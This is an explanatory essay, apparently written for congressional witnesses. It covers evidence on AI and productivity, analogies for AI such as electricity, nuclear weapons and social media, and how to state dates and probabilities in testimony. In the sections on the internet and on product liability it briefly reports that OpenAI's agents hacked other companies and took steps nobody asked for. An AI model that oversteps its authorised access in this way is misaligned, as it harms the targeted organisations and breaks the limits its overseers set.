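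Luck thinks firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 and then reduced the surplus. He tested this by comparing industries and found that those that had kept the most surplus workers cut hours the most after 2022. None of six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries cut hours or which became more productive.

This is good evidence that AI did not cause the speed-up of 2022 to 2024. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because the industry figures stop in 2024 and nearly all the AI agents that companies now use came out after that. However, a national measure that runs into 2026 also supports the sceptics' view. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco adjusts total factor productivity for how hard firms are working their existing staff and machines, and the adjusted figure grew only 0.07% in the year to the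 first quarter of 2026.

Luck also notes that growth in firms' capital has slowed, which would be odd in a technology boom unless statisticians were missing a great deal of intangible investment. Supporters of the J-curve say statisticians are missing that investment. The comparison between industries is harder for them to answer. If the productivity gains predicted by the J-curve had begun by 2024, they should have appeared first in the industries that used AI most.

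The newest official figures are consistent with both views. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% in the third quarter while hours barely changed, which looks more like a technology boom than the pattern Luck described. But quarterly figures are volatile, and the second-quarter estimate had just been revised from 1.4% to 2.1%. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.1%, the figure in the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The difference of 0.7 points is a little less than Atkinson's full point. Some of it came before AI could have mattered, and nobody knows how much of the rest is due to AI.

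The official budget projections that the Congressional Budget Office prepared for Congress in February 2026 assume that AI will raise productivity. The office estimates that a change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth changes the total deficit over ten years by about $300 billion. Luck calculates that the government could have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more than planned over the decade if the recent speed-up in productivity growth turns out to be temporary.

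### The case for slow change

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest argument for expecting AI to spread slowly. It treats electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word does not mean unimportant. The paper uses the word to reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, which people could not manage with what they know about technology. A review on the legal site Jotwell predicts that readers will misunderstand the label, and a busy aide could easily summarize "normal technology" as "no big deal".

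Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations then adapt to them. In slides on the same work, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Each stage has its own pace, so models may improve rapidly without useful products appearing at the same rate, and organisations may take years to adapt to a useful product. Tests of models measure only the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a gap like the one between METR's time horizon and OpenAI's results on its own researchers' tasks.

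Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays in safety-critical work, where they argue that adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do because institutions and regulators limit the speed. American hospitals are a plausible example. They have had plenty of new software in recent decades, but Brian Miller told the Joint Economic Committee in 2024 that hospital operations had hardly changed in the 15 years since he was a medical student, and that labour productivity in the industry had been flat or falling in most of the past 25 years.

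The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He says a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy over decades, even if other countries invent more of it. This depends more on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local uses than on having a few brilliant laboratories. On this view, a committee worried about competition with China should ask which country has the best model and also how many small manufacturers can use AI.

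Slow diffusion does not make AI's effects predictable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, acknowledges that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the expected wave of AI manipulation in elections had not arrived. A legislator who agrees with them that AI will spread slowly still has to watch for harms that nobody predicted.

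### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

The simplest reply is that offices already have the computers and internet connections they need to use AI, so a firm can try a model for the price of a subscription without rebuilding its premises. This removes one cause of the delay in electrification, the wait for cheap power from central stations, although AI companies now need power stations and data centres of their own. The main cause is also weaker, because a law firm has less to scrap than a factory owner in 1905, who had a large investment in shafts and belts to protect. But the law firm does have procedures, insurance policies and fee structures that assume people do the work.

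A product can get better and cheaper quickly but still spread slowly if customers don't know how to reorganise around it. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that the price of information technology fell much faster than the price of electricity had, yet firms adopted electricity faster and more evenly across sectors.

People who expect fast change also point to AI's use and revenue. Electric light took 20 years to reach 3% of American homes. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the following June Lucas said that such applications had "taken the world by storm". AI companies' sales have also grown very fast. This is strong evidence that people want the product but weaker evidence of economic change, because asking a chatbot a question is more like switching on a light than rebuilding a factory. Even in factories, total motor power grew tenfold in a decade without much effect on productivity.

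The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion in annual AI sales would be about a third of 1% of it, even if every customer were American. Sales could double several times and still be a small part of the economy. They can also understate AI's effect, because many people use it for free and customers may gain far more than they pay. A committee could better judge whether AI is changing an industry by asking what share of the industry's work is now done with AI, and how costs and waiting times have changed.

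The most important reason AI could change society faster than electricity did is that it may do some of the reorganising itself. Electrification had to wait for architects and engineers who understood the new factories. An AI model can already help a company redesign a procedure, write the software for it and teach the staff how to use it. If models get good enough at this, a shortage of experts would slow AI much less than it slowed electricity and computers, and improvements in AI would shorten the delay in adopting it.

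AI companies have already reorganised their programming around AI, which is some evidence that organisations can make this change quickly. But those companies are about the easiest case, because their staff understand AI, programs can test much of their work automatically, and they need no regulator's permission to change how they write code. A model could draft a new admissions process for a hospital in an afternoon, but the hospital's doctors, lawyers and insurers would still have to agree to it. People who expect fast change can answer that new firms built around AI may take customers from firms that hesitate, as new factories did in the 1920s. That competition would speed up change more in open markets such as accounting than in public hospitals or courts.

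The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that does not make it continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, but it shows only that the first few years cannot settle the question, since one would expect a slow start both from a technology like electricity and from one that will later do most human work. David himself cautioned in *Computer And Dynamo* that the parallel with electricity has many limitations if taken literally, and he was writing about computers that could not redesign anything.

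### When to use the comparison

A witness can usefully bring up electricity with a legislator who sees AI as an issue for technology companies. In the 1920s, productivity growth sped up across nearly all of American manufacturing, in firms that sold food and textiles as well as those that sold motors. This example can help an agriculture or health committee see why it should study AI.

If the member asks when the change will come, the witness should stop talking about electricity and turn to measurements of AI, with whatever range of dates they support. Members will remember the comparison longer than the qualifications, so the qualification has to be part of it:

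> "I compare AI with electricity because almost every industry can use it. Electricity took about 40 years to transform factories, but AI could be faster or slower, so I wouldn't use the comparison to predict when AI will change society."

A sceptic who cites electricity's 40-year delay as a reason to expect slow change from AI should say which cause of the delay will recur, such as the time hospitals need to approve new procedures, and what evidence would show that it no longer applies. The sceptic should also mention that factories' productivity rose more in the ten years after they reorganised than in the previous thirty.

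## Comparing AI with nuclear weapons, social media and other precedents

Witnesses who want legislators to worry about AI usually compare it with things such as nuclear weapons, pandemics or social media rather than with electricity, which few people fear. They also often compare it with the internet and with products that need a licence, such as aircraft and drugs. Legislators already associate each of these with a policy, so a senator who accepts a comparison is more likely to support the matching policy, such as a treaty if AI is like a nuclear weapon or leaving it alone if it is like the internet.

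### How a comparison brings a policy with it

Witnesses who compare AI with something familiar, such as nuclear weapons or social media, sometimes explain how the two are alike. The comparison usually also suggests a policy, but they often don't state it.

Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* and listed what each one leads policymakers to notice. For example, people who see AI as a product think about safety rules and purchasing, while those who see it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons think about rival states. Maas argues that a comparison can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose.

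His examples from internet policy show how much can depend on the choice of analogy. If data is like oil, it belongs to whoever extracts it. If it is like labour, the people who generate it have a claim to it, and if it is like sunlight, everyone should share it.

But comparisons have limited power. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, participants read a description of crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement, but most of the "virus" group recommended it too. A good comparison may therefore shift a few votes on a committee, but it probably won't convert members with firm views.

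### Nuclear weapons

When an interviewer asked Senator Bernie Sanders in September 2026 whether he equated AI with nuclear weapons, he said no, because AI's potential danger was "probably greater", according to Gulf News' *Sanders says AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons*. He and Representative Greg Casar had recently proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and international agreements. By contrast, Nancy Mace had used nuclear technology to argue for competing when she opened a hearing a year earlier. She recalled that the country "once competed for dominance in space or nuclear technology" and said it was now in a race for leadership in AI, according to the U.S. House of Representatives record.

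Mark Beall used the Cold War to argue for both competition and cooperation in his statement to the House hearing on competition with China in June 2025. Beall (2025) wanted America to "dominate" the commercial and military race, and complained that Chinese military researchers could obtain American technology in ways that would have been unthinkable in the Cold War. He then cited the Cuban missile crisis to argue that nobody could win a separate race to superintelligence, and that the two countries might need a treaty.

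In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. One of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. It also concludes that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. Chinese officials who hear that America intends to out-compete them militarily may be just as suspicious of an offer to negotiate about superintelligence.

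The nuclear comparison suggests a short wait followed by a sudden change. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and the first bomb exploded in 1945. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep fission research secret before any bomb existed, and he was right about the danger, which makes him an attractive example for people who warn about AI. But physicists could estimate the energy a chain reaction would release before anyone had built a bomb, while nobody can calculate what a superintelligence would do or when one will exist. The bomb also had a first test on a known date. AI has improved through dozens of models, and people may never agree on which was the turning point.

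In 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter calling for the AI industry to slow down. *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* (Sanger and Volz) calls it a deliberate echo of Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. But Einstein warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb and urged the government to speed up American research. His letter is therefore a better precedent for legislators who want to stay ahead of China than for the computer scientists who want to slow down.

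Researchers also point to differences in how governments could control AI and nuclear technology. Private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled nuclear technology from early on, and software is much harder to inspect than uranium. No event has produced agreement about AI's risks the way the bombing of Hiroshima did about the risks of nuclear weapons. Some of the works that Hatz reviewed propose controlling advanced chips as governments control nuclear material, because only a few companies make them. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it.

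Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is still useful, because people can also learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and because the bold proposals of the 1940s make it easier to discuss bold proposals now. These are good reasons for researchers to study nuclear history, but weaker reasons for a witness to mention the bomb in five minutes of testimony, with no time to explain which parts of the history apply.

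At an event in the Capitol in April 2026, Sanders said that four companies would spend nearly $700 billion on data centres that year, equivalent to the cost of the Manhattan Project every three weeks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). The comparison is roughly right, since $700 billion a year is about $40 billion every three weeks, and the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or between $30 billion and $40 billion in today's money. It indicates the scale of investment in AI but not how soon that investment will pay off.

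### Pandemics

In 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that the world should treat possible human extinction from AI as seriously as "pandemics and nuclear war". García Martínez showed British parliamentarians the list of signatories so that they didn't have to rely on a campaigner's word. The signatories were comparing how much attention the risks deserve, but a listener could easily think they were claiming that AI would spread like a virus.

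Comparing AI with a pandemic is a good way to explain how quickly AI could change society, because people who lived through early 2020 remember small case numbers becoming large within weeks. A witness can use that memory to explain why waiting for obvious harm may mean waiting too long. The comparison suggests a policy of preparation, such as monitoring and emergency plans.

Covid infected people whether they wanted it or not, while most organisations have to choose to adopt AI. An epidemic also slows as it runs out of people to infect, and nobody knows what the equivalent limit for AI would be. Legislators still disagree about the Covid shutdowns, and a member who thinks governments overreacted in 2020 may take the comparison as a reason to do less.

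Witnesses also warn that AI could help cause a pandemic, which is a different claim from saying that AI resembles a virus. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told senators in July 2023 that AI could make large-scale biological attacks possible in as little as a couple of years, WKBN reported. To judge his warning, a committee needs tests of how much a model helps someone trying to make a pathogen.

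### Social media

Legislators bring up social media themselves. At the July 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said, "We can't repeat the same mistakes we made on social media." In September 2024 he told another hearing that he feared Congress would again do "too little too late", according to the transcript published by Hendrix. He said social media companies had asked Congress to trust them and Congress had learned not to. He and Senator Josh Hawley had drafted a framework that included licences for companies developing high-risk AI, an independent oversight body and liability for harm.

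Witnesses who cite social media don't have to explain the precedent or persuade members that it matters. The comparison also doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence. A member who expects AI to change society slowly can still believe that Congress should have acted sooner on social media.

Members mean different things by "the mistake". Some mean that Congress acted too late, while others mean that it trusted the companies or failed to protect children. Each version leads to a different law. At a Senate hearing on children's screen time in January 2026, Maria Cantwell told the witnesses, "you're basically saying AI is way worse. So it's time to step up". One witness, the psychologist Jean Twenge, wanted a minimum age of 16 for social media and of 16 or 18 for AI companion apps, according to Fox News' *Children are at risk of forming romantic bonds with AI chatbots*.

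An age limit for social media extends naturally to chatbots, which some of the same companies have built into the same apps. But it would do nothing about AI agents that break into computers or AI systems that speed up AI research. If a witness opens with social media to explain how fast AI research is moving, legislators may spend the rest of the hearing asking about children.

Social media is better evidence of how quickly Congress acts than of how quickly AI will improve. Facebook started in 2004 and had a billion users by 2012. The Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal sponsored with Senator Marsha Blackburn, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Even a popular bill on a familiar, 20-year-old technology can fail, so a legislature that wants rules for AI by a certain date has to start early, whether AI improves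 quickly or slowly.

The comparison with social media makes it easy to overlook the drawbacks of acting early. Social media apps did much the same things in 2024 as in 2014, so a law from 2014 could still have suited them fairly well. AI models have changed much more since 2023, and a law designed for that year's chatbots might not have been useful for regulating agents. Legislators may also prepare for the wrong harm. When Blumenthal listed AI's existing harms in 2024, he began with foreign interference in elections, which AI increased less than many people had expected. People who expect slow change can therefore argue that Congress should wait until it knows which harms are real, while those who expect fast change can reply that some measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents, would be useful whichever harms appear.

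Opponents of regulation can also cite social media as a precedent. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what their users post, and American companies went on to lead the industry. A member who values that success may not think Congress made a mistake. Researchers still disagree about how much social media has harmed teenagers, so a sceptic can argue that the alarm over social media was a panic and that Congress is about to repeat it with AI.

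García Martínez found that the harms of social media helped some British parliamentarians see the need to plan ahead, but others said that if governments couldn't even get videos of suicides off the internet, they had no hope of managing something as powerful as AI. ControlAI agreed with them, but argued that this was a reason to act now, because nobody can uninvent a technology after its release.

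This reply is easy to remember, but it only partly answers the objection. The parliamentarians doubted that governments could control AI, and telling them that the problem is urgent doesn't make governments more able. Explaining why AI might be easier to control than social media would be more convincing. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and they need enormous data centres to do it. A regulator could inspect those companies much more easily than it could check every post on social media, where billions of people can upload videos. This argument is weaker for models that anyone can download. Legislatures can also still act after a technology has spread. Since December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts, although this may not work well.

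### The internet

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House committee in April 2025 that America had led "the Industrial Revolution, the Space Race, the Internet Age" and could lead again in AI. Among other things, he wanted Congress to open government data to AI developers and set a single federal standard to avoid differing state laws, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025). In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies, President Trump called AI "bigger than the internet ever was" and said he didn't want to restrict the people building it, according to Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*.

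The internet is a precedent for slow development followed by rapid adoption. Researchers connected the first computers to its predecessor in 1969, but most American homes were not online until around 2000. Internet companies' share prices then crashed while the number of users kept growing. The crash is a useful example for a legislator who thinks a fall in AI share prices would prove the technology unimportant, or that a rise proves it important.

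People usually cite the internet to argue for light regulation, but its history also supports public spending, since the American government paid for much of the early network. The internet's names also suggested different policies. Maas, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who notes that "Information Superhighway" suggests a national road system under federal rules, while "World Wide Web" suggests something that grew naturally and that nobody could regulate.

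The comparison with the internet is weakest for AI agents. The internet mostly carries what people send over it, while an agent can take steps that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's did. The internet's effects also grew as more people joined, while some of AI's effects, such as cyberattacks, need only a few users.

### Aircraft, drugs and bridges

At the Senate hearing on AI agents on 30 September 2026, Hawley said, "At the end of the day, they're a product." If a company made one recklessly and it crashed a hospital's emergency room, he said, the company should be responsible, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports. Comparing agents to products allowed him to propose a law without settling that question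 or predicting how fast AI will improve.

ControlAI also compares AI with products to argue that AI companies should have to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. García Martínez told parliamentarians that engineers must show a bridge can bear several times its expected load, drug companies must run trials before selling a medicine, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new agency like those for nuclear energy and airplanes, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

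Hawley's version of the product comparison would make companies pay after something goes wrong, as toaster manufacturers do, while ControlAI's would make them get permission first, as drug companies do. Calling AI a product doesn't settle which is right, so a witness who favors ControlAI's version has to explain why AI is more like a drug than a toaster, for instance because a failure could harm millions of people at once, too many for any company to compensate. Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI in 2023, but in 2025 he called government approval before release "disastrous", as thezvi recounts in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*.

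People who compare AI with aircraft or drugs assume that its release can wait until it is ready. An aircraft regulator checks a design that stays mostly the same for years. If a review of an AI model took a year, and the length of tasks AI can handle kept doubling at METR's latest rate, the best models at the end of the review could handle tasks about ten times as long as the best models at the start. Opponents of licensing would say the regulator would always be testing an obsolete model while foreign rivals moved ahead. Supporters would answer that licensing is partly meant to slow AI development.

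Engineers also know what a bridge has to do and can calculate whether it will hold, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI, so a regulator would have to develop tests while enforcing them. Licences for release could miss much of the risk, because AI companies use their newest models internally, including for AI research, before selling them. Maas criticises product-safety rules for ignoring risks during development. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn recommended compulsory evaluations during development and internal use, which would cover some of that risk.

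*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) objects more broadly to treating AI as an ordinary tool. People who see it that way expect to manage it with gradual safeguards and lawsuits, but it may affect society in ways that nobody can fully trace to one person's decision. This is a better argument against relying on product rules alone than against having them, because a hospital would still want compensation if a reckless company's AI agent disabled its computers.

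García Martínez also mentions that the conversation can drift to bridges or drugs and use up the meeting, so one example is usually enough.

### Frankenstein, *Jurassic Park* and *The Matrix*

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat at the June 2025 hearing on competition with China, opened it with a clip from *The Matrix* and a warning about a rogue AI army. Speakers can also use *Frankenstein* to argue about responsibility, because Frankenstein abandons the creature he made. *Jurassic Park* suits an argument about haste, since the park's owner trusts safeguards that fail.

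Members know the stories about AI from novels and films and can retell them to constituents, but a writer decided how each one ends, so they are not evidence about AI or how fast it will improve. Worse, they make it easy for opponents to mock the warning. In September 2026, Trump called the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities" a hoax. The experts who testified to the Senate that month were worried about software agents, which don't need physical bodies.

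The loss of credibility is hard to measure and isn't always serious. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, called the hearing that began with a clip from *The Matrix* the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Krishnamoorthi also proposed a bill requiring AGI to obey the laws that apply to humans. A film clip probably harms a legislator's credibility less than an expert witness's, because the committee has invited the witness to provide evidence.

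### Testing a comparison

Before the Vietnam War, American officials reasoned by analogy with Munich and Korea, but Vietnam turned out differently from both. The Rockefeller Foundation uses this example to warn against relying on any single metaphor for AI. Witnesses can reduce this risk by testing a comparison against the decision the committee has to make.

Suppose a committee is considering whether to require testing by outside experts before the most advanced AI models are released, and a witness plans to compare these models to aircraft. The witness should first list the similarities. A crash can kill people who had no say in the aircraft's design, few companies build large aircraft, and passengers can't check the engines themselves. Much the same is true of advanced AI.

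The next step is to list the differences that matter for this decision. When comparing AI with aircraft, it matters that aircraft regulators have established tests, that a new aircraft doesn't help design its successor, and that companies use AI models before releasing them.

Finally, the witness should ask whether the other side could use the same comparison. An opponent could point out that certifying an aircraft takes years and that only a few very large companies can afford it. The witness can still use the comparison but needs an answer to this objection, perhaps a time limit for the tests or an exemption for smaller developers. If a comparison supports both sides equally well, as nuclear weapons did for Sanders and Mace, the witness should use a narrower part of it or leave it out.

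After this test, the witness might say:

> "Before an aircraft carries passengers, its maker has to show a regulator that it is safe. I think the most advanced AI models need an outside check too, because a failure could hurt people who never chose to use them. But we don't yet have agreed tests for AI, and companies use new models themselves before they sell them, so copying the rules for aircraft wouldn't be enough."

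An aide can test written testimony by crossing out the comparison and reading what remains. Without the aircraft comparison, this witness still gives the committee a reason for outside checks and two problems to solve.

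## Giving dates and probabilities

Legislators usually ask when AI will change society, and a witness cannot answer that by comparing AI with aircraft or electricity. The witness can instead give a date, a range of dates, a probability or a conditional statement. For example, a witness asked when AI will take over all the research at a leading AI company could say "by 2028", "some time between 2027 and 2035", "a 50% chance by the end of 2028", or "if AI leads half the research at any company, Congress should require monthly reports".

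A single date is easy to remember and to write into a bill, but it sounds certain, and people will notice if it passes without the predicted change. A range shows the uncertainty better, though listeners tend to remember only the end that suits them. A probability lets a legislator weigh the danger against the cost of preparing, provided the witness also states the period it covers.

Conditional statements avoid the argument about timing, because a member who expects the event in 2027 and one who expects it in 2050 can still agree on what to do if it happens. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes thresholds for automated AI research. A company that exceeded one would have incentives to move resources to other work, such as safety research or new applications. But somebody has to measure whether a company has crossed the threshold, and that warning has to come early enough for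 Congress to act. If a law takes two years to pass and the danger comes six months after the warning, Congress has to pass the law before the warning comes.

### How people understand "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for a chance above 66% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. Verma, Howgego and Padma describe a survey that asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries what such terms meant to them. On average, people's answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended. If legislators do the same, they will underestimate the chance of an advance that a witness calls "very likely" and overestimate the chance of a disaster that a witness calls "very unlikely".

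Individuals also differ widely. One person may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review. Experts disagree too. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. This may be because forecasters consider even a 10% chance of an avalanche high. AI researchers may use "likely" the same way when they talk about extinction.

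Official scales also define the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives NATO's range for "likely" as 60 to 90%, while the IPCC's goes up to 100%. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20% in the standard for American intelligence reports, so a senator who reads those reports could take a climate scientist's "very unlikely" to mean twice the intended risk.

Publishing a table that defines probability words such as "likely" helps only slightly, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. Putting the number next to the word works much better. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four formats on 924 people using the American intelligence scale. Average agreement with the scale was 66% when the text gave the range in brackets after each term, and 32% when people saw no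 numbers. The psychologist David Budescu recommended the same format in a 2016 proposal to the IPCC, and wanted authors to be free to narrow the range when they had the evidence, as in "likely (65–75%)".

Witnesses may worry that legislators will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments on this, with 5,780 participants. Stating uncertainty reduced trust only a little, and mostly when the researchers used words instead of a numerical range. Those experiments concerned facts about the present, so Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc's 2012 experiments on forecasts are closer to a hearing about the future. Their participants played managers deciding whether to pay for salting icy roads. People who received probabilities trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions than people who received only a temperature, and forecasting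 errors did less to stop them from acting. None of the participants was a legislator facing an election, but the results give a witness no reason to leave out the range.

A probability can still mislead if it is given without a time period. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10 to 20%, and that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts it at over 10% within a decade. Hinton's estimate covers 30 years (Fortune, 2026), so the two are less similar than they look. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's figure would be at least 1% a year and Hinton's about 0.4 to 0.7%. Axios also notes that researchers may use "10%" to express great uncertainty about something unprecedented, while most people compare it with the risk they would accept when flying.

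### Dario Amodei on biological weapons, July 2023

Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate included a range of dates, a verbal probability and a condition. He said in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) that some steps in using biology to cause harm required knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks. In a six-month study, Anthropic and biosecurity experts had found that the AI of the time could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to fill in all of them if developers and governments did not put safeguards in place.

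He based the extrapolation on three trends. Companies were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying the low figures gives growth of about 5.7 times a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 20 times. Over two to three years, that compounds to between 32 and 8,000 times. Like Brockman's figures in 2018, these figures measured inputs, so he also had to use judgment to arrive at a date.

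The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) lists five senators as present, so most of Congress would have learned of the warning secondhand. News reports shortened it. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* changed Amodei's two to three years to "as little as two years". The Washington Times (2023) opened by reporting Anthropic's warning that AI tools "will fuel" the spread of bioweapons, without the condition about safeguards that Amodei had put at the end of his sentence. He could have made the condition harder to cut by starting with "Unless companies add safeguards…"

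The period he gave ran from July 2025 to July 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with little training make such weapons. Several other developers took similar precautions that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. No large AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known.

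The lack of an attack does not refute Amodei, because he was talking about what AI could do without safeguards, and companies added them. The companies' precautions do not prove him right either, because "we cannot rule it out" is a much weaker claim than "AI can fill in every missing step". A fair test would remove a model's safeguards and measure how much it helps novices with harmless versions of the same laboratory work. Amodei was right about when the companies would start treating the risk as serious, but his testimony would be easier to judge if he had named a test like this and replaced "substantial" with a number.

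### Geoffrey Hinton's "maybe a year", September 2026

On 16 September 2026 Hinton briefed members of Congress at the Capitol. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* reports that he thought they had "maybe a year", and little longer, to put safeguards in place. HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* says he told reporters this afterwards. There is no transcript of the briefing. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator who attended.

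Hinton gave a deadline for action rather than a date for an event, which makes his statement hard to check. If Congress has done nothing by October 2027 and life seems normal, critics will call the warning false, and supporters can answer that the last chance passed unnoticed. To make the statement checkable, Hinton would have to say which safeguards would stop working after a year and what people would see if he were right. Less than three months of that year have passed, so it is too early for a verdict.

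Hinton's deadline conveyed urgency. Two months later Common Dreams repeated it alongside a call from Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, to regulate AI companies because "it can't wait until 2027". But most of Hinton's year falls in 2027, after a new Congress takes office, and a member can't tell from "maybe a year" whether a bill introduced in January 2027 would be in time.

Hinton supported the deadline by saying that predictions for superintelligence had shrunk from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and then to a few. Bengio had similarly told senators in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that he, Hinton and other leading researchers had revised their estimates of "decades or even centuries" for human-level AI. These revisions show that experts were surprised, but they are not separate evidence that the newest estimate is right. A forecaster who expects to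 shorten an estimate again next year should shorten it now.

In 2016 Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) cited this prediction six days before the briefing, as an argument against sweeping AI rules. Hinton had by then admitted the mistake, explaining that cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them and that he had modelled the whole profession on one former student, who disliked people and did nothing but read scans.

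The mistake is a good reason to doubt Hinton's forecasts about jobs. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI will become dangerous, because much of the error was in inferring what hospitals would do with AI from what it could do. But he presented AI's abilities and hospitals' use of them as one prediction with one date, so Townhall could use the missed date against everything else he said.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's even odds, September 2026

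Two weeks after Hinton's briefing, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies could automate the whole process of AI research "any year now", and put the chance at about 50% by the end of 2028. The probability and date are specific, but the event is harder to observe. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, defines one version of it as the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, and companies don't have to announce that they have reached it.

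Companies' own reports offer a partial check on the forecast. Google DeepMind publishes thresholds for automated AI research, and as of October 2026 it listed them as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Anthropic rated none of its research in August as free of human involvement. As far as outsiders can tell, the predicted event has not happened, and the forecast has two years left.

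Even then, one result cannot show whether 50% was a good estimate. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Others have given different odds for similar milestones by the same date. Jack Clark of Anthropic said more than 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher put the odds a bit below 30%, up from about 15%.

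| Forecast | Chance by end of 2028 | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Redwood Research | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

A committee can learn more from a witness's average score over many past forecasts than from a single forecast. Members could ask all witnesses, including sceptical ones, for that record before a hearing.

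### How recent forecasts have scored

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with results. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they said "six months", listeners should have expected six to 18 months.

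| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
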